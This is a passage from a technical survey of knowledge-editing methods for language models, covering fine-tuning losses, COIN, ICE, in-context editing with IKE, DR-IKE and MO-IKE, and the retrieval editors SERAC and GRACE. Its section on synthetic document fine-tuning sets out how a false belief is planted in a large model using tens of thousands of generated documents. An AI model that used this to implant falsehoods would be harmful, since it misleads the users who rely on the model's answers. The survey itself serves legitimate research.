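Sequential editing causes a more basic problem. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that MEND's success on Llama-3-8B was zero or close to it in every sequential test, whatever the batch size. The paper explains that the editor network learned to adjust gradients from the original model, but after the first edit, the gradients come from a changed model that it was not trained on. *PropMEND* (2025), which extends MEND so that edits reach the consequences of a fact, identifies the form of the training losses as another major limitation. Standard MEND takes its gradient from a single input and output, such as a question and its answer.

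### What each kind of fine-tuning trains

Fine-tuning needs no editor network, but researchers use the term for several different losses. Let *q* be the direct prompt and *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ the tokens of the new answer. FT-M applies the usual cross-entropy loss to the answer and masks the prompt, so the model learns to produce the answer but not the words of the question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT-M}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

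FT-L originally changes a single layer and limits how far its weights can move. Its loss also covers only the answer tokens, but it predicts all of them from the last position of the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT-L}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid q)$$

This difference causes problems when an answer has more than one token. If the new answer is "Los Angeles", FT-L trains the model to produce both "Los" and "Angeles" immediately after the prompt, rather than "Angeles" after "Los". The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the loss is lowest when each is 0.5.

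Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, compared FT-M and FT-L on Llama-2-7B-chat, applying each to five layers. FT-M succeeded on 100% of direct prompts in all four datasets, while FT-L succeeded on 36% to 59%. The limit on weight changes may account for some of this gap, but one of FT-L's errors is what we would expect from its loss. The model wrote "Bordabrielle" when the new answer was "Gabrielle Bordaberry".

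LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the form of the weight change instead of its size. It freezes *W* and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds to *W*:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA can be combined with any of the losses above, so readers can't tell from the name what the model learned to predict. LoRA also doesn't remove the dependence on wording, since the gradient still comes from the same text.

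A more direct remedy is to train on many paraphrases. The parts their gradients share add up, while the parts specific to one wording get little reinforcement. Liu and colleagues optimised RoSE over eight phrasings for the same reason. In fine-tuning, though, the benefit depends on what else the paraphrases have in common.

### Facts that depend on the text before them

Fine-tuning can also train a model on a whole passage, teaching it to predict each token from all the tokens before it. Models first learn facts this way, and it avoids breaking the passage into triples. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained this way often can't recall a fact unless the prompt includes the text that came before it in the passage.

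Zhou and colleagues took 975 passages from AKEW, a dataset based partly on CounterFact. One passage moves the Polish activist Marek Edelman's working life to London, then describes his role in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising and his career as a cardiologist. Each passage comes with several unfinished statements about its facts, in the order they appear, and the researchers also turned these statements into questions. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the passages using LoRA, its variant AdaLoRA, and ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP layer. They then scored the models' answers with BERT Score, which measures similarity in meaning, and ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording.

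The models recalled facts near the end of a passage much less accurately than those at the beginning. Between the first position and those after the sixth, BERT Score fell by as much as 38.3% and ROUGE-L by as much as 56.0%. The decline appeared with all three training methods, on both models, and with both statements and questions. To test whether later facts were simply harder, Zhou and colleagues put the original preceding text back in front of each query, after making sure that it did not contain the answer. The probability of the right answer then recovered almost completely. This suggests that the model had stored many of the facts it failed to recall, although some of the recovery may not come from the edit, because related text can make an answer easier to guess even for an unedited model.

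Zhou and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, based on a simplified transformer and a single training step. Two tokens receive nearly all the attention, one relevant to the fact and one that merely happens to be nearby. The training step links the new answer to the combination of the two. If both get equal attention and the learning rate is 0.8, their formulas give the following scores:

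| Tokens in the prompt | Score of new answer | Score of old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant token and context token | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Relevant token only | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Without the context token, the new answer loses part of its support. The old answer depends only on the relevant token, so its score rises when that token receives all the attention. Zhou and colleagues' theorem shows that gradient-based training can produce context reliance. It does not show that context reliance is an inherent consequence of such training, as they claim, because it assumes a learning rate below 1. With a higher rate, the same formulas would put the new answer ahead with or without the context token.

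The problem was hard to remove. Training for 10, 20 or 30 steps made little difference to the decline. Zhou and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found a steeper decline in larger models. Splitting passages into sentences helped slightly with later facts but hurt recall of early ones, probably because a sentence on its own may not show who "he" is. Paraphrasing the passages lowered scores at every position and did not stop the decline. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases added noise, or that keeping the meaning the same strengthened the reliance on context.

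### Training the model to do without the earlier text

Their own method, COIN, adds a loss that compares the model's predictions with and without most of the preceding text. For a passage of *T* tokens, this alignment loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\big)$$

The first distribution uses all tokens up to *t*, and the second uses only the last *k*. Zhou and colleagues set *k* to 5 for instruction-tuned models and 10 for pretrained ones. Another loss discourages weight changes in directions that ordinary text uses often, much like the second term in MEMIT's objective.

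COIN reduced the decline in ROUGE-L from 41.8% to 22.9% and the decline in BERT Score from 30.5% to 19.1%. The table gives overall ROUGE-L scores (F1, which balances missing words against extra ones) for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. UnKEBench is a second dataset of passages with invented facts.

| Method | AKEW statements | AKEW questions | UnKEBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.6 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
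| LoRA | 46.6 | 41.0 | 23.7 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |
| COIN | 60.2 | 47.0 | 44.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning tripled the score on AKEW's statements, which resemble the passages, but added only 6 points when the same facts were asked as questions. The small gain is partly due to wordiness. The edited model's output contained more of the correct answer's wording (60.9%, up from 42.5%), but also extra words that lower the score. When asked for a biologist's date of birth, for instance, a fine-tuned model began with "According to his birth certificate", a phrase from the training passage, and never gave the date.

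Two other editors, UnKE and AnyEdit, depend even more on wording. They attach a passage to one query written for it and can reproduce the passage when given that query. But they scored no more than 2.1 points above the unedited Llama model on AKEW's statements.

COIN's short window could have a side effect that these tests would miss. The last five tokens often leave out the subject's name, so the loss may teach the model to produce a fact after a common phrase such as "later moved to", whoever the sentence is about. Zhou and colleagues found that the model kept its abilities on GLUE, a set of general language tasks, after 256 edits, but GLUE would not show whether the model had also applied Edelman's move to London to other activists.

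### Distilling a prompt into the weights

If a model generalises well from a fact in its prompt, another option is distillation, which trains the weights to reproduce what the model does with that prompt. Qi and colleagues call their version Consistent In-Context Editing (ICE). Unlike ordinary in-context editing, ICE changes the weights, so the finished model does not need the fact in its prompt.

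The aim is for the model to give the same output whether or not a statement of the new fact, *c*, comes before the query *q*. ICE therefore adds a second term to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c,q)\,\|\,p_\theta(x\mid q)\big)$$

Ordinary fine-tuning gives the model one correct answer and treats everything else as equally wrong, whereas the added term gives it a full distribution of plausible text to match. Qi and colleagues show that the context *c* is essential, because text the model samples without it leaves the training objective unchanged.

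In the running example, GPT-4 writes several versions of *c*, such as "Tim Cook is employed by Amazon." The model being edited receives *c*, the direct prompt and the new answer, and continues the text five times. ICE then trains it on the new answer and these continuations with *c* removed. ICE repeats this for up to 25 steps, sampling from the updated model each time, and keeps every weight within 0.0005 of its earlier value.

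The table compares the percentage scores of ICE and the two fine-tuning baselines on Llama-2-7B-chat. "Recent facts" is a set of new facts from Wikidata. Portability here covers rephrased questions and questions about an edit's consequences.

| Method | Recent facts: success | Recent facts: portability | Recent facts: locality | zsRE: success | zsRE: portability | zsRE: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
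| FT-L | 45.6 | 34.7 | 34.8 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 51.4 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 59.3 | 41.5 | 100.0 | 54.5 | 53.8 |
| ICE | 100.0 | 61.0 | 46.4 | 100.0 | 55.5 | 57.0 |

ICE's clearest advantage over FT-M is in preserving unrelated answers. It also produced more natural text after the answer, as measured by how predictable that text was to the original model. Its lead in portability is only one or two points and depends on λ and the model. On zsRE, changing λ from 1.0 to any of the four other values that Qi and colleagues tried lowered ICE's portability to between 50.7% and 52.1%, below FT-M's. On GPT-2 XL, ICE trailed FT-M on all three datasets that include a portability test. Qi and colleagues expected weaker results there because GPT-2 XL is worse at using information in its prompt.

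It is unknown whether a model trained with ICE keeps the flexibility of the prompt it imitates. Qi and colleagues compared ICE only with other ways of changing weights, not with the same model given the fact in its prompt. There is reason to expect some loss, because GPT-4 varies the statement *c* but the query *q* is always the same direct prompt. The model therefore learns to imitate how its prompted version continues after one question, and gets no examples of how that version answers a reworded question or a question about the headquarters of Tim Cook's employer.

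### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning supplies that variety through the training text, but it takes much more resources. Slocum and colleagues, who used it on Llama 3.3 70B, started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the new fact is true. For the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the description would include supporting background and consequences. It would also explain details that a bare triple leaves out, such as why the cakes don't burn.

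A language model then proposes types of document, such as academic papers and news articles, and comes up with specific ideas for each type. It writes the documents in full, then criticises and revises them. Each fact gets 40,000 documents averaging 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens in total. Slocum and colleagues put a short tag at the start of each document and leave the tag out of the loss. They mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages and train LoRA adapters, usually of rank 64, to predict the text of the whole collection. Without the tags and web pages, the trained model tends to bring up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions.

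Varied documents should help the model handle rewording because no single phrasing or preceding sentence reliably predicts the fact. A news report and a recipe introduce the baking temperature in different ways, so the model can reduce its loss across all the documents only by linking the temperature to baking cakes. Zhou and colleagues' paraphrases may have failed because they changed the style of a passage but kept its meaning, so much the same information could still come before each fact. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also differ in model size, training method and amount of text.

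Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many distinct prompts they used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the documents were all paraphrases of the original description. More variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions about the fact, so a large set of paraphrases seems to be enough for those. But it greatly improved indirect uses, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, where the model has to apply the oven temperature even though the question doesn't mention it. Varied documents thus seem to help the model connect the fact to other things it knows.

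Revising the documents so that they agreed with the description and clearly stated the fact improved the results substantially. Making them more realistic did little, and attributing claims to well-known institutions made no difference. Synthetic conversations worked as well as documents when the model trained on both sides of the conversation, but less well when the loss covered only the assistant's replies, as it usually does in chat training.

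Fewer than the full 40,000 documents can be enough. The implanted fact usually begins to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and for more plausible facts, repeating a smaller set works about as well. Facts that contradict basic knowledge need more text and are still easier to dislodge when someone challenges them. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 generating the documents for one fact with Claude Haiku 3.5, the model they used for most experiments.

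## In-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt

The simplest in-context edit is a single sentence placed before the question, such as "Tim Cook works for Amazon" to change Tim Cook's employer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses this method and describes it as more flexible than MEMIT because the fact doesn't need to follow a specific structure.

*Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested the one-sentence version on GPT-J with 2,000 CounterFact edits. An edit counted as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. This happened on 99.7% of direct prompts and 91.0% of paraphrases. But the model also applied the new answer too widely, seemingly because it had learned to answer "Amazon" in general rather than a fact about one person. On neighbourhood prompts,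 which here would ask about other Apple employees, it gave the correct answer the higher probability only 37.9% of the time, compared with 83.2% without the sentence.

### Demonstrations that show where an edit applies

The worked demonstrations in IKE, which Zheng and colleagues proposed, show the model when to use a new fact and when to ignore it. Each demonstration contains a new fact, a prompt and the right completion. In a *copy* demonstration, the prompt repeats the wording of the fact, which teaches the model to take its answer from the text. An *update* demonstration asks for the same fact in other words. A *retain* demonstration asks about something the fact doesn't affect, and the completion is the original answer. A short IKE prompt for the running example could look like this, with one invented demonstration of each type, in that order:

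```
New Fact: Sundar Pichai works for Intel.
Prompt: Sundar Pichai works for Intel.

New Fact: Satya Nadella works for Nokia.
Prompt: The company that employs Satya Nadella is Nokia.

New Fact: Mary Barra works for Toyota.
Prompt: Alfred Sloan worked for General Motors.

New Fact: Tim Cook works for Amazon.
Prompt: The company that employs Tim Cook is
```

If *f* is the new fact, *C* the demonstrations, *x* the question and *y*\* the new answer, in-context editing aims to make *P*(*y*\* | *x*, *f*, *C*) as high as possible when *x* is in scope. When *x* is out of scope, *P*(*y* | *x*, *f*, *C*) should stay close to *P*(*y* | *x*), the model's ordinary prediction.

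IKE chooses the demonstrations by nearest-neighbour search. A small sentence encoder converts the edit (its direct prompt, old answer and new answer) and every record in a training set into vectors. IKE takes the records with the highest cosine similarity to the edit and places the most similar ones last, closest to the question. A full prompt has 32 demonstrations, of which 4 are copy, 12 are update and 16 are retain.

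Zheng and colleagues removed or changed these ingredients one at a time on GPT-J. The table gives success rates in percent. It omits the direct prompt because success there was at least 99.6% in every case.

| Contents of the prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood prompts |
|---|---|---|
| New fact alone | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| Full IKE, 32 demonstrations | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| Only 4 demonstrations | 83.5 | 67.5 |
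| Demonstrations chosen at random | 95.8 | 45.0 |
| No copy demonstrations | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| No update demonstrations | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| No retain demonstrations | 99.8 | 11.5 |

Update and retain demonstrations have opposite effects on how widely the model applies the new fact. Without retain demonstrations, every example shows the new answer being repeated, and the model repeats it even more indiscriminately than with no examples. Removing the update demonstrations makes the model too reluctant to apply the fact to a paraphrase. Copy demonstrations hardly matter, presumably because models copy readily anyway. The choice of examples matters mostly for neighbouring facts, where random selection lowers the score by 32 points.

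IKE also worked better on larger models. With OPT-175B, it reached 98.8% on paraphrases and 85.1% on neighbourhood prompts. Locality was also the weaker result in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), where IKE with Llama-2-7B scored 99.6% on direct zsRE prompts and 99.2% on rephrased ones, but only 64.1% on locality.

### Why new wordings are seldom a problem

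An in-context edit puts the new fact in the prompt as text, so the question doesn't have to match a stored key, whereas a ROME edit requires that match. Attention can carry "Amazon" from the stated fact to the end of the prompt if the model identifies the question as being about Tim Cook's employer. The model does this using what it learned about language in training, including that "employs", "works for" and "is on the payroll of" express the same relation. The edit should therefore cover any wording the model can interpret, even one that nobody anticipated.

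The test results fit this account. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Ma and colleagues found that IKE gave the new answer for 98.0% of CounterFact's paraphrases. When they put a Wikipedia passage about the subject before the question and replaced the subject's name in it with a pronoun, IKE still succeeded 83.5% of the time.

A sentence also specifies which relation has changed, whereas ROME and MEMIT often make the new answer more likely for any question about the subject. Zheng and colleagues measured this by dividing the new answer's probability under the edited relation by its average probability under other relations:

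$$\frac{P(o^*\mid s,r)}{\mathbb{E}_{r'}\,P(o^*\mid s,r')}$$

A ratio near 1 means the model is about as likely to say "Amazon" when asked about Tim Cook's birthplace as when asked about his employer. The ratio was below 1.1 for 24.1% of ROME's edits, but for only 1.0% of one-sentence edits and 1.7% of IKE's.

These experiments measure only answers, so the role of attention remains an inference. Sutradhar and Roger observed that Qwen3-8B tends to cite the prompt for such facts, which is more direct evidence that a model uses information in the prompt.

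A model can understand the new fact in its prompt and still not base its answer on it. Zheng and colleagues replaced the short fact with a longer Wikipedia passage in 100 cases, changing the passage to support the new answer. Success fell to 75% with IKE's demonstrations and 65% without them. Later tests of the one-sentence version were also much less favourable. Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, introduced the fact with "Imagine that" and found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the new answer for 61% of direct prompts and only 34% of paraphrases. Part of the gap probably comes from scoring, since the model had to output the new answer, not just prefer it to the old one. "Imagine that" may also lead a chat model to treat the fact as a supposition that it can drop.

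### What a contrary sentence does to the same prompt

Suppose someone adds an objection to the end of the example prompt:

```
New Fact: Tim Cook works for Amazon.
That is wrong. Tim Cook works for Apple.
Prompt: The company that employs Tim Cook is
```

The ability that lets the model use the new fact in the prompt applies equally to a later objection. Both name the subject and the relation and offer an answer. The demonstrations lead the model to rely on whatever follows "New Fact", but none of them shows what to do when someone disputes it. The objection is also closer to the question and matches the answer stored in the weights.

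A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose they favour Apple over Amazon by 20 to 1, and that reading the new fact multiplies the odds of Amazon by 200. Amazon is then ahead by 10 to 1. If the objection is equally persuasive, it divides those odds by 200, and Apple is again ahead by 20 to 1. The objection can restore the original answer without being stronger than the edit, because the weights already favour that answer. Real models may not combine evidence this neatly.

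Some direct evidence suggests that an in-context edit often leaves the old answer with much of its probability. Zheng and colleagues compared the old answer's probability before and after each edit to GPT-J. The old answer kept at least half of its original probability in 49.5% of cases with IKE, compared with 0.7% with ROME. These probabilities are small, since the reported drops imply that the old answers averaged only about 8% before editing. The test also measures the model's output, not its weights, and the old association is still in the weight matrix after a ROME edit too.

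A model can give its old answer even when nobody disputes the new fact. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit that changed the language of the animator Ivan Ivanov-Vano from Russian to French. With IKE's demonstrations, the model still answered "Russian". Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed choice of demonstrations.

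Explicit objections have a far larger effect. When Ma and colleagues added their conflicting prompts, IKE's accuracy on Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 98.0% on paraphrases to 1.3%, and the model gave the old answer 49.3% of the time. They conclude that the new fact had suppressed the old memory without erasing it. In-context editing can't have erased the memory, because it doesn't change the weights. But the result doesn't show that the old answers came from memory, because one of the two conflicting prompts states the old answer and the model could have copied it.

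The reversion rate of 49.3% suggests that the model may be copying the old answer from the objection. Ma and colleagues give a single score for both prompts. If it is an even average, the rate is about what we would see if the model nearly always reverted when the objection named the old answer and hardly ever when it didn't. This is a guess, and separate scores could show that it is wrong. The prompt that doesn't name the old answer also tells the model that the correct answer is "something else", so a model that abandons "Amazon" is following the latest instruction. Whether this counts as a failure depends on who should be able to change the fact.

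The lack of support in the weights also cannot be the whole explanation, since weight edits lose much of their accuracy under these objections too. In one example conversation from Ma and colleagues, an unedited model kept its true answer when challenged, which is limited evidence that ordinary training supports a fact more firmly than either kind of edit does.

An in-context edit can also lead a model to decline to answer. Wang and colleagues used RAG-RL, a retriever trained to find supporting documents for question answering, to build editing prompts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the retrieved text contradicted what the model had learned, the model often replied that it could not determine the answer.

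### Repetition, order and the speaker

Repeating the new fact might help if it is competing with other claims. Wang and colleagues tested this on CounterFact by including the target edit two, four or eight times while keeping the update and retain demonstrations the same. Success on direct prompts was 79.3%, 76.7% and 78.3%, respectively. Success on paraphrases rose slightly, from 72.3% with two copies to 77.0% with eight. Repetition added little when nothing in the prompt disputed the fact. The experiment did not test whether repetition helps more when the prompt contains an objection, or whether a user could make the model abandon the fact by repeating the objection.

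The evidence on whether prompt order affects editing is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that shuffling IKE's demonstrations changed success by 0.2 points on paraphrases and 1.9 points on neighbourhood prompts. Nafee and colleagues found that outputs were stable in most cases when they reordered the examples. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, success on direct prompts ranged from 77.0% to 91.0% across random orders. None of these three experiments reordered competing claims. Ma and colleagues placed the objection immediately before the answer, so their result doesn't separate the effect of its content from the effect of its position.

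A model can still recall an earlier fact in the prompt after later ones are added. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-J a series of dated facts, such as who was US president in 2010, 2017 and 2021, and then asked about the earliest date. With all the facts in the prompt, the right answer kept 88.0% of the probability it had when its fact was first added. With ROME, which wrote each fact into the weights in turn, it kept 0.08%. The model could accept all the facts in the prompt because they had different dates, but it has to choose between undated statements that conflict, such as "Tim Cook works for Amazon" and "Tim Cook works for Apple".

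The same claim could carry different authority in a system prompt, a user's message or a retrieved document, but none of these IKE experiments varied the source. The closest evidence comes from weight edits, where Park and colleagues found that distractors did more damage in a user's message than in plain text. In-context edits may be similarly sensitive to what users say, but this is an inference. Ma and colleagues also didn't test how much the concession in one of their conflicting prompts contributed.

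### Training the choice of demonstrations

IKE selects demonstrations by similarity, which doesn't guarantee that they help. Nafee and colleagues' method, DR-IKE, trains a small retriever based on whether the edit works. The retriever chooses only the retain demonstrations, and DR-IKE keeps IKE's copy and update demonstrations. The retriever has a frozen BERT encoder with 29 million parameters and one trainable layer, which scores each candidate. DR-IKE converts the scores into probabilities and adds candidates in order, starting with the most probable.

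After each addition, the language model answers the edit question. The reward *r* is +1 if it gives the new answer and −1 if it doesn't, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t r_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability of choosing candidate *a*ₜ at step *t*. This makes helpful candidates more likely and harmful ones less likely. A threshold, initially zero, controls how many to include. Whenever an added example turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the threshold rises to the highest probability among the candidates still unused. The language model's weights stay fixed, so the method also works with models that are available only through an online interface.

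On 100 CounterFact edits with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DR-IKE raised success on direct prompts from IKE's 76% to 89%, and on paraphrases from 67% to 81%. It used about 3 retain demonstrations per prompt instead of 16 and cut the time per iteration from 6.5 to 3.8 seconds. However, retention of neighbouring facts fell from 76% to 66%, and from 57% to 46% on Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, although Nafee and colleagues say that DR-IKE preserves accuracy on unrelated questions. The drop follows from DR-IKE's reward, which counts only whether the new answer appears. Each retain demonstration gives the model an example of disregarding a new fact, so removing some is an easy way to make the edit succeed. Ranking the retain demonstrations and keeping the top half preserved neighbouring facts better, with 78% retention and 86% success on direct prompts.

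Wang and colleagues designed their August 2026 method, MO-IKE, to correct this. Its retriever can pick copy, update and retain demonstrations in any order, and it can choose to stop at any point. The reward for a finished prompt is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{edit succeeds}] - \lambda_{1}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{paraphrase fails}] - \lambda_{2}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{neighbouring fact changes}]$$

with both penalties set to 1. A prompt that gets the edit and the paraphrase right but changes a neighbouring fact scores 0, while one that gets all three right scores 1. DR-IKE would reward the two equally.

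MO-IKE trains its retriever with group relative policy optimization. It samples eight prompts for each edit and computes each prompt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the prompt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four prompts score 1 and four score 0, those that scored 1 get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The retriever then becomes more likely to make the choices that led to the better prompts.

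The table gives Wang and colleagues' CounterFact results in percent. "One sentence" is the version that begins with "Imagine that".

| Model | Method | Direct prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | One sentence | 55.3 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| | IKE | 78.0 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| | DR-IKE | 85.0 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| | MO-IKE | 92.0 | 79.0 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | One sentence | 91.0 | 75.3 | 31.3 |
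| | IKE | 98.7 | 94.7 | 46.3 |
| | DR-IKE | 99.3 | 96.0 | 30.0 |
| | MO-IKE | 98.3 | 94.3 | 53.0 |

Averages over five training runs on the Llama model are more reliable. In these runs, MO-IKE averages 91.1% on direct prompts and 63.4% on neighbouring facts, compared with 87.1% and 41.0% for the strongest earlier method trained by reinforcement learning. MO-IKE's small lead on paraphrases disappears, as it scores 77.7% and the earlier method scores 79.1%. On Qwen3-4B, the newer model, ordinary IKE already handles direct prompts and paraphrases almost perfectly, so trained selection mainly helps protect other facts.

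The penalties explain only part of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues removed both, the Llama model still kept 50.0% of neighbouring facts, compared with 34.7% for DR-IKE. Much of the gain probably comes from the freedom to mix and order all three types of demonstration. Multiplying the penalty for changed neighbours by 100 left retention unchanged at 57.7%, which suggests that something other than the reward limited it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the limit is in-context learning itself.

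The retriever's training seems to carry over between models. A retriever trained with Llama-3.2-3B performed about as well on Mistral-7B as one trained for Mistral. The retriever helps less when the facts are more varied. On UniEdit, a dataset of 311,000 edits from many domains, MO-IKE with the Llama model succeeded on 51.3% of direct prompts and 28.3% of paraphrases, and preserved only 14.3% of neighbouring facts.

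Neither group included text disputing the new answer when training its retriever or testing its method, so the retrievers could not learn which demonstrations help a model keep an edit when a prompt contradicts it. None of the candidate copy, update or retain demonstrations showed a model keeping a new fact after someone denies it, either.

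## Retrieval and memory editors, which decide when an edit applies

In the IKE tests, the prompt always contained the edit that the question was about. A system that stores a thousand edits has to find the right one and detect when none applies. Retrieval-based editors use a scope gate for this. They differ in what they store, how the gate compares a question with an edit, and what produces the answer when the gate finds an edit that applies.

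### SERAC: a classifier and a second model

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, put three parts around the original model, which itself stays unchanged. The edit memory holds each edit as text, such as "Who employs Tim Cook? Amazon". The scope classifier, *g*, reads an edit *z* and a question *x* and estimates the probability that the edit applies. The counterfactual model, *h*, is a small language model that reads both and answers as if the edit were true. When a question arrives, SERAC scores every stored edit, takes the one with the highest score, *z*\*, and returns

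$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} h(z_*, x) & \text{if } g(z_*, x) \ge 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *f* is the original model.

Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of edits and questions labelled as in or out of scope, and the counterfactual model on in-scope questions with their new answers. Neither step uses the original model, so one trained editor can be used with several models. A faster version of the classifier converts the edit and the question into separate vectors and measures the distance between them. A slower version processes the two texts together, so it can compare individual words.

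With 10 simultaneous edits to T5-large (770 million parameters), SERAC answered 98.6% of in-scope zsRE questions correctly and changed 0.9% of the answers to unrelated questions. A harder version of the test added true-or-false questions and logical consequences, and used unrelated questions that resemble the edited ones. On this version, the figures were 91.3% and 2.8%.

### GRACE: a replacement state within a set radius

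GRACE works inside the model. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a codebook to one layer, and each entry in it has a key, a value and a radius. The key, *k*ᵢ, is the hidden state that reached the layer when the model made the error. The value, *v*ᵢ, is a replacement for the layer's output, which GRACE trains for 100 gradient steps so that the model gives the new answer. The radius, εᵢ, sets how close a later hidden state must come to the key. If *k*ᵢ is the nearest key to an incoming state, then

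$$h^{(l)} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } d(h^{(l-1)}, k_i) < \varepsilon_i \\ f^{(l)}(h^{(l-1)}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *d* is Euclidean distance and *f*⁽ˡ⁾ is the layer's ordinary computation. In models that generate text, GRACE replaces only the state at the last token of the prompt.

GRACE changes the radii as edits arrive. An edit far from all existing keys gets its own entry with a default radius. If an edit lands near a key with the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius. If the nearby key has a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. Suppose the key for Tim Cook's employer has a radius of 1, and an edit with another answer lands 0.8 away. Both radii become 0.4. A rewording that lies 0.6 from the Tim Cook key, on the side away from the new key, received the edit before but no longer does.

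### MeLLo and plain retrieval: edits as text in the prompt

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, designed MeLLo for questions that depend on an edit indirectly. It prompts the model to split the question, draft an answer to each part, and compare the draft with the closest stored edit. In outline, the running example would go like this:

```
Question: In which city is Tim Cook's employer based?

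Part 1: Who employs Tim Cook?
Draft: Apple
Closest edit: Tim Cook works for Amazon. (contradicts the draft)
Answer: Amazon

Part 2: In which city is Amazon based?
Draft: Seattle
Closest edit: Tim Cook works for Amazon. (no contradiction)
Answer: Seattle
```

MeLLo uses its contradiction check to decide whether an edit applies. Its similarity search always returns a stored edit, even when none is relevant, so the model has to determine whether the retrieved fact bears on its draft answer.

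A simpler method retrieves an edit and adds it to the prompt. He, Song and colleagues call their version Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR) in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025). A retriever converts the question and all stored facts into vectors and selects the facts with the highest cosine similarity to the question. The language model then picks the fact that matches the question, or replies that none does. If it picks one, SCR labels it "Updated Fact" and puts it in the prompt with the question. Otherwise, the model gets only the question.

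### How accuracy depends on the gate

Let *r* be the chance that the gate fires with the right edit on an in-scope question. If accuracy is *a* when it fires and *b* when it doesn't, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = ra + (1-r)b$$

The value of *b* is usually close to zero, because an unedited model is unlikely to give the new answer. With invented values of *a* = 0.98 and *b* = 0.01, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.93 if the gate fires 95% of the time, and 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.11 if it fires 10% of the time. The part that produces the answer is equally good in both cases, and making it perfect would raise accuracy by only 0.002 in the second.

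Mitchell and colleagues measured SERAC's parts separately. On easy in-scope questions, the classifier was right 98.5% of the time and the counterfactual model 99.6%. On hard ones, the classifier fell to 85.5%, while the counterfactual model still scored 98.7%, so nearly all of the loss on hard questions comes from the classifier. If *b* is zero, the formula gives 0.98 for easy questions and 0.84 for hard ones. An equal mix would average 0.91, which agrees with the measured 91.3%, although the real mix may have been different.

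### What stops a gate from firing

SERAC's gate can fail to fire when a question uses a different name for the subject. In results that Hsueh and colleagues compiled, SERAC succeeded on only 17.8% of questions that replaced the subject with a synonym, compared with 88.8% for IKE, which has the fact in its prompt from the start. With the invented values of *a* and *b*, SERAC's score would imply that the gate fired about 17% of the time. The true rate could be higher if the counterfactual model also had trouble with the synonyms.

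Judging from how the gates work, pronouns, fill-in-the-blank questions and long preceding text should also lower *r*. If the last sentence is "Which company does he work for?", a gate can't identify "he" when that sentence is its only input. Using the whole conversation as input makes this possible, but the gate then has to pick out one short question from a lot of other text.

A simplified calculation shows the cost of the extra text. Suppose an encoder averages the vectors of all the tokens it reads. The question has 10 tokens and the passage before it has 300. The question's average vector matches the stored edit exactly, and the passage, which is about the same person, has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it. If both averages have length 1, the similarity of the combined text to the edit is

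$$\frac{10 + 300 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{10^2 + 300^2 + 2 \times 10 \times 300 \times 0.6}} \approx 0.62$$

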